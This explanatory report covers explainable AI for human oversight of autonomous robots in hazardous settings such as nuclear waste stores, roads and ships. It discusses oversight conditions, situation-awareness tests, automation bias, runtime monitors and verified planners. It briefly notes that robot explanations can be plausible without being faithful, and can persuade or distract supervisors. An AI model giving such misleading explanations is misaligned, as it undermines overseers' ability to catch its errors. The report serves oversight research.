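# Explainable AI for human oversight of autonomous robots in high-stakes work: design goals and measured results

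## What does a person who oversees an autonomous robot have to do?

An autonomous robot uses its own software to choose its next action, so no person has to command each move. Companies and public bodies use such robots, or plan to, where people would be in danger or where a robot's mistake could kill someone, such as in nuclear stores, disaster sites, public roads, shipping lanes and operating theatres. Many of these plans keep a person in charge. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships to ships that people supervise or support from shore. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026.

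Human oversight means that a person monitors an autonomous system and has the power and knowledge to correct or stop it. European law requires it for high-risk AI systems. This person, the supervisor, may stand beside the robot, ride inside it or sit at a desk many kilometres away.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a hypothetical wheeled rover that patrols a store of steel drums containing low-level radioactive waste. The rover takes a radiation reading at each of several waypoints, keeps a set distance from the drums and avoids areas of high radiation where it can. On the way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, its software interprets some sensor data as an obstacle, so it abandons B and drives to Waypoint C. Its supervisor, watching a screen outside the store, sees only that the rover has turned away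 from a place it was supposed to inspect. The supervisor can't tell whether something is really blocking the path or whether, for example, dust on a lens has caused a false detection that will leave the drums around B unchecked.

### Inside the robot

Most robot software of this kind has three parts. Perception turns raw sensor data into statements about the surroundings ("there is an obstacle between A and B"), the planner chooses what to do next, and the controller turns that choice into motor commands. For the planner, Luckcuck and colleagues propose a "belief-desire-intention" agent, a program that keeps lists of what it treats as true, its long-term goals and the goals it is now pursuing, and picks among plans that people wrote in advance. These plans can include explicit conditions. One condition in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), which also concerns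 a nuclear inspection robot, is that the agent holds no belief that there is dangerous radiation at its present location. Self-steering ships often have more layers. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) places a high-level planner above separate mid-level and short-term collision avoidance, and supports all of them with functions that track other vessels and predict where they will go.

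These divisions matter to the supervisor because the same odd movement can start in any part, and each part needs a different remedy. If the perception system detected an obstacle that wasn't there, the route to B is still good and the camera needs attention. If the planner followed a bad rule, the rover will make the same wrong turn again. A faulty controller is worse in one respect, because it may also garble the supervisor's new instructions.

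### Notice, understand, decide, intervene

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which the supervisor monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes. The intervention then changes what the supervisor has to monitor.

Noticing depends on the screen as much as on the person. If the display updates the rover's position only once a minute, the turn towards C may be over before anyone can see it, and if it shows forty other numbers, the supervisor may miss the one that matters. Understanding means working out what the cue is evidence of. Gaube and colleagues treat both noticing and understanding as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify acting. A supervisor with a low threshold will interrupt a rover that was doing fine, and one with a high threshold will let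 real faults pass. The threshold depends partly on how serious the consequences of each mistake are.

The supervisor may decide to leave the robot alone. Finally, intervening takes authority, skill, willingness and an action that is still available. For example, the supervisor might halt the rover, send it back to B, drive it by hand or report the problem to its engineers.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of successful oversight. The least demanding is handover, in which the person takes control once the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because the supervisor has to recognise bad behaviour and judge whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person intervenes on errors and leaves sound behaviour alone so reliably that the pair outperforms either one working alone. People other than the supervisor can also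 oversee the robot on a longer timescale. An engineer may study weeks of logs, and a nuclear inspector may examine the rover's software before it enters the store.

### Three working arrangements

The steps feel different in practice depending on who has to act first. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields and sorted them by what the person had to do.

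In six of them, the machine proposed a plan, such as which unmanned vehicles to send to defend a base or how to keep two aircraft apart, and the participant accepted it, refused it or chose another. A rover working this way would stop and ask for approval before driving to C. The machine doesn't act until the supervisor decides, and the supervisor can take as long to think as the situation allows.

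In five studies, people supervised a machine that was already acting. Licensed operators watched an automated system run a simulated nuclear plant and stepped in when the automation was interrupted. In a much simpler task, participants put a small robot back on its track whenever it strayed. Here the rover drives to C unless someone stops it, so a supervisor who is looking elsewhere in effect approves the drive.

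In the remaining six experiments, participants only monitored a self-driving car or a robotic squad member and never needed to take control of it. Strictly speaking, this is not oversight, because participants had no power to correct the machine. Such experiments can show whether a person noticed and understood what a machine was doing, but not whether that person would have stopped it.

Some systems act so fast that a person can't be expected to catch an error before it happens. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on people working with AI in military operations, uses the term "on the loop" for these cases. The person can still switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on.

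### What a supervisor needs

An attentive person with a good screen can still be ineffective as a supervisor. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight exists chiefly to reduce risk, and argue that it works if and only if the supervisor meets four conditions.

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button provides it only if the button works, because a broken one offers what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) requires that a person can override an autonomous ship's navigation system at all times. A failed communication link can make this impossible, as in a hypothetical case from *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023). An operator controlling a crewless ship from a centre on shore sees that it will hit another vessel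 unless it changes course, but cannot send a command because the link has failed. The ship falls back on its own collision-avoidance system, which makes a mistake, and people die.

That operator fully met the next condition, epistemic access. This means knowing enough to do the job, even if imperfectly, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do.

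Self-control means that supervisors can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion and boredom undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, add that experts who move from doing a task to overseeing a machine that does it may find the new work monotonous and remote from their skills. This also affects the last condition, fitting intentions, which requires the supervisor to want to reduce the risk. For example, someone whose pay depends on the rover finishing its round on time has a reason not to challenge the detour.

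An explanation of the robot's behaviour directly provides only one of the four conditions, epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list features of the system, the person and the workplace that help or hinder oversight, and mark which conditions each one affects. Making a system understandable, through explanations, what-if analyses or log files, supports only epistemic access, while training can support all four.

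The conditions partly depend on one another. Understanding the rover may make the job less dull, and a stop button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. But explanations help with the other conditions only indirectly and within limits, since they cannot repair a broken radio link. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On that account, an overseer who is given explanations but no means to act is not responsible for the outcome, though others may still blame them.

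### Explanation, transparency and interpretability

Writers on the subject use "explanation", "transparency" and "interpretability" loosely, and often interchangeably. An explanation is information from or about a robot on why it did, will do or will not do something. Transparency is the display of a system's goals, reasoning and expected results, whether or not anyone asked for them. A decision procedure is interpretable, in the sense most useful here, if a person can follow how it gets from inputs to choices without a separate explanation.

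The rover could be transparent, explainable and interpretable. It is transparent if a map always shows its route, its next waypoint and the obstacle it has detected. It gives an explanation if the supervisor asks "why did you go to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B?" and the software answers that its sensors indicate an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not collide with obstacles. Its planner is interpretable if it consists of written rules that an engineer can read, though the neural network that recognises objects in the camera image probably is not.

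"Transparent" has two meanings in robotics. For a remotely driven machine, it may mean that the technology seems to disappear, so operators feel they are handling the distant scene themselves. van de Merwe and colleagues call this "seeing-through". Oversight calls for what they call "seeing-into", where the display makes the machine's workings visible.

The National Academies distinguish transparency from explanation by time. Display transparency helps people understand a system in the moment, while explanations are mostly about decisions already made. This is a reasonable description of much current practice, but it is too narrow as a definition. Luckcuck and colleagues also want the rover to answer questions such as "why can't you go to Waypoint X?", which an inspector could ask before the rover has moved. The software would simulate the instruction, find that X is too close to a drum,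 and report the rule that blocks it.

### Situation awareness and how to test it

All this information should give the supervisor situation awareness. In the standard definition, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, it has three levels: perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. At level 1, the supervisor sees that the rover has turned. At level 2, the supervisor understands that it is avoiding something it has classed as an obstacle. At level 3, the supervisor foresees that the round will end without a reading at B. The National Academies stress that the supervisor has to be aware of the AI system itself, including its status and the information it is using, as well as the world around it.

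Oversight is harder from a distance. Linkov and Vanžura (2021) point out in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* that remote drivers cannot feel the car's speed, the slope of the road or the weight of the load, and cannot hear an engine starting to fail.

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. While a participant works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments, blanks the screens and asks questions about the situation at each of the three levels. For the rover these might be "Which waypoint is it heading for?", "Why did it leave its route?" and "Which waypoint will have no reading at the end of the round?" The experimenter then marks the answers against the true state of the simulation, or against answers from experts who know everything about it, and resumes the task. Linkov and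 Vanžura note that good questions concern only things that matter to the task and have objective answers that are clearly right or wrong.

Less disruptive methods exist, but each has a drawback. With real-time probes, the experimenter asks questions one at a time while the task continues and also records how long the person takes to answer. But the screens stay on, so participants can look up the answer, and in one common version they may put off a question until they are less busy. Self-ratings are simpler still, since people just score their own awareness on a scale after the task. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reports the argument that these ratings reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. This matters for oversight because a supervisor who wrongly feels well informed is in a dangerous position. The paper recommends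 SAGAT as the best current practice.

SAGAT can't be used on public roads, where nobody can freeze the traffic, and researchers disagree about whether its interruptions disturb the work. It also tests what participants know, so someone who answers every question correctly might still fail to stop the robot. Critics also dispute the underlying concept of situation awareness. Some regard it as a label for a bundle of mental activities, while others describe a cycle in which people's expectations steer what they look at, and what they see revises those expectations.

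### What the supervisor believes, feels and does

Those expectations come from a mental model, a person's working idea of how a robot behaves and why. A supervisor who knows that the rover treats any unfamiliar shape as an obstacle will expect detours when a maintenance crew leaves tools on the floor. The National Academies committee believes that explanations in fast-moving work mainly help supervisors improve this model for later incidents, and that supervisors rely on the live display to make decisions during the current one.

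Workload, the mental effort a task demands, is low when a supervisor watches one quiet rover and high when they watch six while an alarm sounds. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes how both extremes make mistakes more likely, since too little work leads to inattention and too much leaves no spare capacity. Explanations could reduce workload by saving the supervisor from guessing why the rover turned, or increase it by giving them more to read.

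Trust is an attitude, a person's readiness to rely on the robot. It is calibrated when it is high where the robot is reliable and low where it is not. For example, a supervisor might trust a rover's steering but doubt its vision in dusty corners. In an influential account that the National Academies use, the researchers Lee and See identify three sources of trust: how the system makes people feel, whether it behaves and communicates as they expect a competent colleague to, and whether they understand its reasoning. Only the third requires an explanation to be informative, so a fluent explanation in the right jargon could raise trust whatever its content.

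Reliance is what people do with a system's advice or actions, regardless of how they say they feel about the system. A supervisor who complains about the rover but approves every route it proposes relies on it completely. Experimenters who know which proposals are sound can score reliance directly by counting hits (accepting correct advice) and correct rejections (refusing wrong advice).

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. A supervisor makes an error of omission by overlooking a damaged drum because the rover raised no alarm, and an error of commission by approving a route through high radiation because the rover suggested it. Reliable machines make the problem worse, because a supervisor can reasonably look away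 from a system that seldom fails, and so may not be watching when it does. Warnings do not always restore attention. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

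## Why are explanations proposed for robots in dangerous work, and which goals recur?

Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits in their plant and readily tell when one is malfunctioning. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, contrasts this with modern AI systems, many of which are "black boxes" that give the user little information about how an input led to an output. People who call for robots to explain themselves mostly want supervisors to have some of the kind of knowledge that reactor operators have of their circuits. But they work in different industries, have different audiences in mind and don't all want explanations for the same purpose.

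### Nuclear and other hazardous sites

Members of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) helped to write *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in radioactive, toxic and similar environments. The paper says that wherever software decides what a robot should do, people must be able to understand why it made a decision and to "verify that the correct decision will be made under all circumstances". Understanding alone would not satisfy a regulator, because a good reason for a robot's detour doesn't show that its next detour will be sensible.

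According to the white paper, developers and regulators need evidence before the robot goes to work, while front-line workers should find it "demonstrably trustworthy" and have a say in which tasks it takes over. Luckcuck and colleagues also want explanations to serve both workers and regulators, since a cautious industry needs both groups to trust the machine. They criticise the common practice of building an explainable system first and testing it on users afterwards. In earlier work, they presented scenarios to 16 people with a stake in nuclear safety and asked what each would want to know.

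Explanations can also help engineers diagnose malfunctions. A review for ONR notes that the opacity of machine learning makes a system's malfunctions "mysterious". An engineer who can't find out why a robot failed will struggle to judge whether it's safe to send back in.

### Road vehicles

Research on cars puts more weight on trust. *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's practical guidance for the automotive field, calls explanations "key for building trust" and also connects them with accountability. The explanations may be for a safety driver, who rides in a test vehicle ready to take over, or for a passenger who has no controls. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a review of the field by Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), points out that passengers in a fully automated car depend on trust to feel safe, so the car has to communicate well to ease the discomfort of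 having no control. That aim is reasonable, but it has little to do with oversight because these passengers can't correct anything.

The UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), a report by its advisers on data ethics, focuses more on explanations for officials. It recommends that manufacturers design vehicles so that someone can explain their key decisions, both in defined test scenarios and after collisions or near misses. The recipients would include the body that authorises the vehicle, the company that operates it, the regulator and collision investigators. The report also cites a survey of 4,860 members of the British public, in which 91% agreed that the companies behind self-driving vehicles must be able to explain what their vehicles do, which doesn't require the vehicles to explain themselves. In the same survey, 92% wanted investigators to have all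 the data after a collision.

The audience for explanations is also changing. Since spring 2026, companies have been able to apply to run commercial pilot services in Great Britain without a safety driver. The UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) addresses police, fire and ambulance crews who may have to deal with these vehicles. For example, a firefighter at a crash might need to know whether an empty car nearby is about to move.

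### Ships and defence

In shipping, the person who needs the explanation increasingly works on land. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) examines 12 articles on safety-critical automation that refer to oversight. In the maritime articles, an "autonomy operator" monitors the vessel's condition and the traffic around it, and acts as a backup if the ship's own software can't cope. This operator finds it harder to form an accurate picture of the situation than a crew on the bridge does. The international rules that apply were written for crewed ships and leave the legal basis for intervening unclear.

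A 2018 review of shared control between people and robots, which Saghafian and colleagues cite, lists four questions that a transparent system should let its user ask: why it did A instead of B, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. Only the first is about the reason for a particular decision. A shore operator could learn the answers to the other three in training.

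Researchers in defence and similar fields tend to describe people and machines as a team. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) write about high-stakes systems, where errors are severe, time is short and mistakes probably can't be reversed. They note that operators need to believe the machine will "have their back", which requires access to its intent, function, status and limits.

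*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Cranfield University and the defence company Saab, puts pilots and operators of advanced military systems in a separate category. These experts need detailed information specific to their field, while ordinary users need simple explanations. Developers want information that helps them find bugs, and regulators and insurers want evidence that the system is dependable and meets the relevant standards. The survey also lists official efforts that support the case for explanations, including a programme that DARPA, the American military research agency, formulated in 2015 to help users understand, trust and manage AI.

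### Search and rescue, and surgery

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, think explanations matter more for household robots than for rescue robots, even though rescue work is dangerous. A team of people and robots responding to a disaster usually has little time and limited communication channels, so it may have no opportunity for explanations even when it needs them. Household robots have time to talk, and they often do their tasks differently from how a person would.

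In medicine, Kong and colleagues say that clinicians must understand an AI system's recommendations to trust them and make informed decisions. Their examples are tools for diagnosis, risk prediction, treatment recommendation and image analysis, which all advise a clinician who then decides. This argument would also fit a surgical robot that proposes a cut and waits for approval. If the robot were already cutting, the surgeon would be more like the rescue team, with only moments to absorb a reason and stop the instrument.

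### Six goals for oversight, and one for adoption

Kong and colleagues sum up the benefits of explanations as better understanding, better communication and trust, and smoother coordination. These categories are too broad to test. The literature contains at least six more specific goals that concern oversight, and a design could achieve any one of them while failing at the others.

The most common goals are prediction and understanding. A person understands a robot in this sense if they can say what it will do in a situation they haven't seen before and give the right reason. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) states the aim broadly: "the goal is always to promote human understanding of autonomous agents". It also says that assembly robots often stop when a person enters their workspace, and that they need to stop less often if their human colleagues can anticipate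 their movements.

Situation awareness (SA) at a tolerable workload means that the supervisor can follow what is happening now without spending so much effort that other duties suffer. Saghafian and colleagues describe clear feedback from the machine as "critical for maintaining SA", and Luckcuck and colleagues warn that explanations "should not overload operators with information". This goal differs from understanding how the robot behaves in general. A supervisor could know a robot's habits and still not know where it is, or follow its every move today without being able to predict what it would do in a different building.

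To catch errors, a supervisor has to recognise wrong decisions and leave sound ones alone. The 2021 nuclear white paper recommends that developers begin by copying how human workers do a task safely. One expected benefit is that workers will find the robot's actions easier to understand, which can improve their "ability to identify failures in performing the task". To serve this goal, an explanation has to make a bad decision look bad. If the software gives a sensible-sounding reason for everything the robot does, the supervisor learns nothing about which decisions to reject.

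Tekkesinoglu and colleagues call calibrated trust, which matches the robot's actual reliability, "crucial to foster effective collaboration and safe interactions". They separate a person's general disposition to trust autonomous vehicles, which depends on factors such as personality, culture and news coverage, from trust in a particular situation, which depends on factors such as traffic, weather and the person's mood. They caution that transparency and explanations can't address all of these factors. Explaining why a car braked, for example, won't undo the effects of years of exaggerated marketing.

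Timely intervention means that the supervisor acts effectively while it is still possible to prevent or reduce harm. Saghafian and colleagues say that transparency helps people maintain awareness, "eventually enabling timely intervention". Before acting, the operator has to assess the risk and choose what to do, and may first have to break off another task. Saghafian and colleagues treat oversight as a step beyond transparency because it also requires the power to act.

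Accountability means that someone can establish afterwards why the robot acted as it did and who must answer for it. The UK government's advisers say that an explanation of a collision should be "sufficient to identify and rectify causes of undesirable behaviours". Such explanations are usually for investigators or regulators, who can take weeks to examine a decision the robot made in a fraction of a second. Kong and colleagues distinguish accountability, which requires a justification, from liability, which is a legal or financial obligation. A company could meet its liability by paying compensation without finding out what went wrong.

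Acceptance is a different kind of goal, meaning that people are willing to buy the robot, ride in it or work beside it. It is legitimate and can be a safety goal, because workers who refuse to use a rover remain exposed to radiation. But a supervisor who accepts a robot doesn't necessarily supervise it well, and writers often conflate acceptance with good supervision. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, review robots that explain themselves to people "in the quest to gain their trust". *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* suggests that people who understand how agents reach decisions "may feel more comfortable in using these agents", and also lists efficiency and safety as benefits.

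The goals of gaining trust and calibrating trust are easy to confuse because both use the word "trust", but calibrating trust sometimes means lowering it.

### How each goal is supposed to work, and how to test it

Every goal depends on a series of steps leading from the explanation to some benefit. Any step can fail, so a good test measures the benefit itself. Studies often measure an earlier step instead, or ask people for their opinion of it.

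| Goal | Causal chain it assumes | Measurement that would show success | Measurement studies usually take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and understanding | The explanation corrects the person's mental model, and the better model carries over to new situations | Correct forecasts of the robot's actions, with correct reasons, in unfamiliar situations | Ratings of how well people feel they understand, or a quiz on familiar cases |
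| Situation awareness at tolerable workload | The explanation supplies a missing fact, and the person absorbs it without neglecting other duties | Correct answers to questions during the task, plus performance on the other duties | Probe questions or self-ratings, with a workload questionnaire |
| Catching errors | The explanation exposes a flaw, and the person notices it and rejects the decision | Hits and correct rejections, counted separately, when errors are as rare as in real work | Overall accuracy, or agreement with the system |
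| Calibrated trust | The explanation shows where the robot is weak, and the person relies on it less there and more elsewhere | A match between reliance and the robot's actual reliability, case by case | An average trust rating |
| Timely intervention | The person understands sooner, decides sooner and acts while the action still works | The share of dangerous events in which the person prevented or reduced harm | Time taken to resume control in a simulator |
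| Accountability | The explanation reveals the real cause, so investigators can assign responsibility and engineers can fix the fault | Investigators find a cause that the experimenters planted, and the repair works | Opinions about blame or fairness |
| Acceptance | The person finds the reasons satisfying, feels at ease and uses the robot | Continued voluntary use | Ratings of satisfaction, comfort or willingness to use |

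The questionnaire from *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) illustrates the last column. BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, the kind of planner that Luckcuck and colleagues propose for their rover. The scenarios include a robot making pancakes and a drone delivering supplies. Participants rate statements such as "I trust the autonomous system" and "This explanation of how the autonomous system works is satisfying". They are also asked whether the system can hypnotise mice with its eyes, presumably to check that they are reading the questions.

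Ratings like these are easy to collect and are reasonable evidence about satisfaction. They are evidence about calibration only if the researchers also know how much trust each system deserved. An explanation that raises the average trust rating from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale is helpful if participants had underrated a reliable drone, but harmful if the drone was about to drop its supplies in a river.

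### Where the goals conflict

A detailed explanation takes time to read, which an operator may not have. Larwood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an AI system advises air traffic controllers on where to fit an unplanned landing into the schedule. The case is based on an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In their diagram, the controller and the machine each repeat a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds, and the machine's recommendation is one more thing the controller has to observe.

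Even a correct recommendation can fail at this point if the controller can't understand it or takes too long to work it out. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the system, which Larwood and colleagues call disuse, or follow it without understanding it, which they call misuse. A longer explanation could make the recommendation understandable but increase the delay. Luckcuck and colleagues would accept a less detailed explanation in an emergency, and would vary the level of detail with the listener's role and the time available. Sakai and Nagai similarly argue that a robot that explained everything it did would overwhelm its user without seeming any more reliable.

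This conflict is largely an engineering problem, since the robot can store a full record for the investigator and show the supervisor one line of it. The conflict between reassurance and vigilance is harder to resolve through design, because the same person has to be reassured and vigilant at the same moment.

Supervisors tend to watch a reliable machine less closely, a problem Saghafian and colleagues call the "automation conundrum". The three nuclear regulators worry that some people may second-guess everything an AI system does, while others may assume it is always right and in practice stop checking it. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues add that high trust might reduce drivers' attention and awareness. If so, an explanation that makes people trust a robot could weaken their oversight of it.

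Some arguments for explanations aim to maintain trust in robots, which can make faults harder for a supervisor to notice. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a British standard on robot ethics, BS 8611, which counts the loss of human trust as a hazard and suggests using explanations to restore it. They also cite research in which explanations compensated for "mildly undesirable" behaviour. That is a benefit in a robot that fetches drinks, but in a nuclear store such behaviour may be the first sign of a fault, and an explanation that makes it seem acceptable can lead the supervisor to overlook it. Sakai and Nagai observe that people commonly believe robots don't lie and always know what they are talking about, and propose looking for ways of explaining that preserve these beliefs, though a supervisor would be better off with neither. They also note that explanations can serve to persuade, and even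 to distract, as well as to inform.

The people who receive explanations can also have conflicting needs. The UK government's advisers want the industry to learn from incidents as aviation does, where investigators put learning ahead of legal liability. But they also recommend giving the explanation of an incident to a regulator, who may use it to impose a sanction. A company that expects a penalty has a reason to explain its vehicle's behaviour as favourably as it can. The advisers also acknowledge the need to balance disclosure against trade secrets.

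The operator's interests can also differ from the company's. Saghafian and colleagues point out that operators end up with final responsibility even as their involvement in the system and their understanding of it shrink. An on-screen explanation might then help the company more than the operator, because the company could use it as evidence that the operator had been informed.

### Would something else protect people better?

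A sceptic could accept all of the above and still argue that if a robot can kill someone, its makers should work on preventing that instead of on explaining the robot's next action to a tired supervisor. Much of the support for this view comes from the same authorities that worry about black boxes.

The nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC want technology to be as simple as possible so that engineers can analyse how it might fail, and they say AI may not be the appropriate solution. Where an operator does use AI, conventional equipment can keep its outputs within a safe range, and several independent layers of defence can ensure that safety never depends on one component. The regulators classify AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. In the most demanding category, failure is serious and nobody can check the output in a reasonable time, so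 either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to contain its failures. An explanation given during the event would not help. The regulators are less strict where failure is tolerable. For example, if a robot handles radioactive material inside a sealed glove box, the risk that it damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid.

The 2021 white paper turns this approach into design rules. Developers should use opaque machine learning only where necessary, and should check the most safety-critical software with formal methods, which apply mathematical proof to programs. For the kind of planner that Luckcuck and colleagues favour, a model checker can explore every possible run of the actual program before the robot is deployed and confirm, for instance, that the planner will eventually believe it has reached its goal. The output of a less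 predictable component, such as an image classifier, should pass through a simpler "governor" that engineers can analyse, rather than control the motors directly. While the robot works, a runtime monitor can compare its behaviour with its requirements and force it into a safe state if it violates them.

The white paper suggests one very simple protection, a buffer zone in front of a physical barrier where the software stops the robot from moving forward. The zone's width depends on the robot's stopping distance, *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its braking deceleration. A rover with a top speed of 1 metre per second that reacts in half a second and brakes at half a metre per second squared needs 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 metres to stop. If the zone is wider than that and the brakes work, the rover will not hit the barrier, even if nobody understands why it was heading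 there.

Another option is to make the robot less surprising. Sakai and Nagai describe research on planners that choose the plan a person would expect, which removes the need to explain it. This isn't always possible, because robots have different bodies and abilities from people.

Regulators can also judge a robot by its conduct. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation, proposes ten safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. They include behaving predictably and operating only within the limits of the vehicle's design. The department left out explainability because it considers it, like cyber resilience, "best dealt with elsewhere". The draft principles would therefore require evidence that a vehicle drives well, but would not themselves require explanations of its decisions.

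The consultation also cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, covering 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. Such a record is better evidence of safety than any explanation, but few robots will ever have one. The department expects British fleets to be too small in the short to medium term to show statistically whether they have met a numerical safety target, and a rover that patrols a single waste store will never cover a comparable distance.

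For such machines, developers can build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* sets out a process for building one. A safety case can't remove all doubt. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the UK defence laboratory Dstl, distinguishes assurance from a guarantee and warns that assessors who find no evidence against a system have probably not looked hard enough.

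These alternatives work best against dangers that someone foresaw. A model checker proves that a program has the properties its developers specified, given the program's information about the world. If dust on a lens makes the rover detect an obstacle that isn't there, even a fully verified planner will turn away from Waypoint B. The white paper warns of a "reality gap" between design-time assumptions and the conditions the robot encounters in use. Runtime monitors narrow this gap, but they too can only check for what someone specified.

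*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) describes traditional robot control as deterministic but inflexible, because engineers have to tailor it to each robot and task. Manufacturers are therefore interested in robotic foundation models, large AI models that learn from varied data and adapt to many jobs. Kube and colleagues rated 324 of these models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria. Companies will be tempted to use such models in dangerous places anyway, and the models' decisions will be much harder to verify or explain than decisions based on a list of written rules.

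On balance, the sceptic is right about the order of priorities. Saghafian and colleagues ask whether every system needs to be highly autonomous, and developers should answer that question before designing any explanation. Barriers, monitors and verified planners should then handle the hazards that engineers can identify, especially those that unfold too fast for a person to intervene. Using verified planners also makes explanation easier later, because a planner simple enough to verify is usually simple enough to describe accurately. The supervisor is left to handle failures that nobody anticipated, in machines slow enough for a person to stop.

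## How does a robot produce an explanation, and is it true of the robot?

Most research on explainable robots concerns questions like "why did you do that?", but people who watch robots want to know many other things. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and collected 1,893 questions that the participants would want the robot to answer. The largest category was details of how the robot carried out its task (21.4%), followed by what the robot can do (12.6%) and how well it had done (10.7%).

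Participants also rated questions by importance, and gave the highest ratings to those about how the robot would handle a difficult situation and how it makes sure that it is acting correctly. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating of the 12 categories. The participants were members of the public considering household tasks such as laundry and dishes, so the ranking may not hold for a supervisor outside a nuclear store. It is still plausible there, because a supervisor who knows how the rover will behave in thick dust can prepare for it, whereas an explanation of its last detour comes too late for that.

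A robot needs different abilities to answer different kinds of questions, which Marfil and colleagues sort using the "ladder of causation", a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A robot can answer "What is that?" from patterns it has learned. To answer "What will happen if you turn left?", it needs a model of the effects of its actions. "Why did you do this instead of that?" is harder still, because the robot has to work out what would have happened under conditions that never occurred.

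A robot can also produce a fluent answer without any of these mechanisms. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually caused the robot's action and plausible if the listener finds it convincing, and it can easily be plausible without being faithful. The basic test of faithfulness is to change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same and see whether the action changes. If the rover turned away from Waypoint B because of an obstacle, deleting the obstacle from its information should send it to B, but if it still drives to C, the obstacle was not the reason.

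### Robots that plan with beliefs and goals

This test is easiest for a planner that keeps its beliefs, goals and plans as separate, readable items, like the one Luckcuck and colleagues propose for the nuclear rover. Their paper, dated October 2022 but put online in June 2026, presents a design they had not yet built. A "Central Executive" contains the planner and a separate program, the Explainer, and receives information from every other part of the rover. Two parts may exchange data directly only if the Central Executive receives the same data at the same time.

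When the rover switches its destination from Waypoint B to Waypoint C, the Explainer stores the raw sensor data, the obstacle the planner inferred from that data, the new plan, and the event that triggered it.

When the supervisor asks about the detour, the Explainer traces this record back from the change of plan to the belief, and from the belief to the sensor data. It puts these steps into a sentence and can attach a picture of the supposed obstacle so the supervisor can check whether the obstacle is real.

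The question "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" needs another method, because the rover has never tried to go there and so has no record to consult. The Explainer performs a dry run, in which the planner searches for a plan as usual but the rover doesn't move, and then reports the rule that made the search fail. Existing planners of this kind would need some modification before another program could start such a search. Developers could then ask the software the same questions in a simulated store, one safety rule at a time, before attaching it to a robot.

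Dry runs can answer some of the hypothetical questions that participants in the household study rated highest, but the result depends on the information the planner has at the time. If a dry run today shows that the rover would not approach a drum, an inspector still can't tell from it what the rover would do on a day when its map is wrong.

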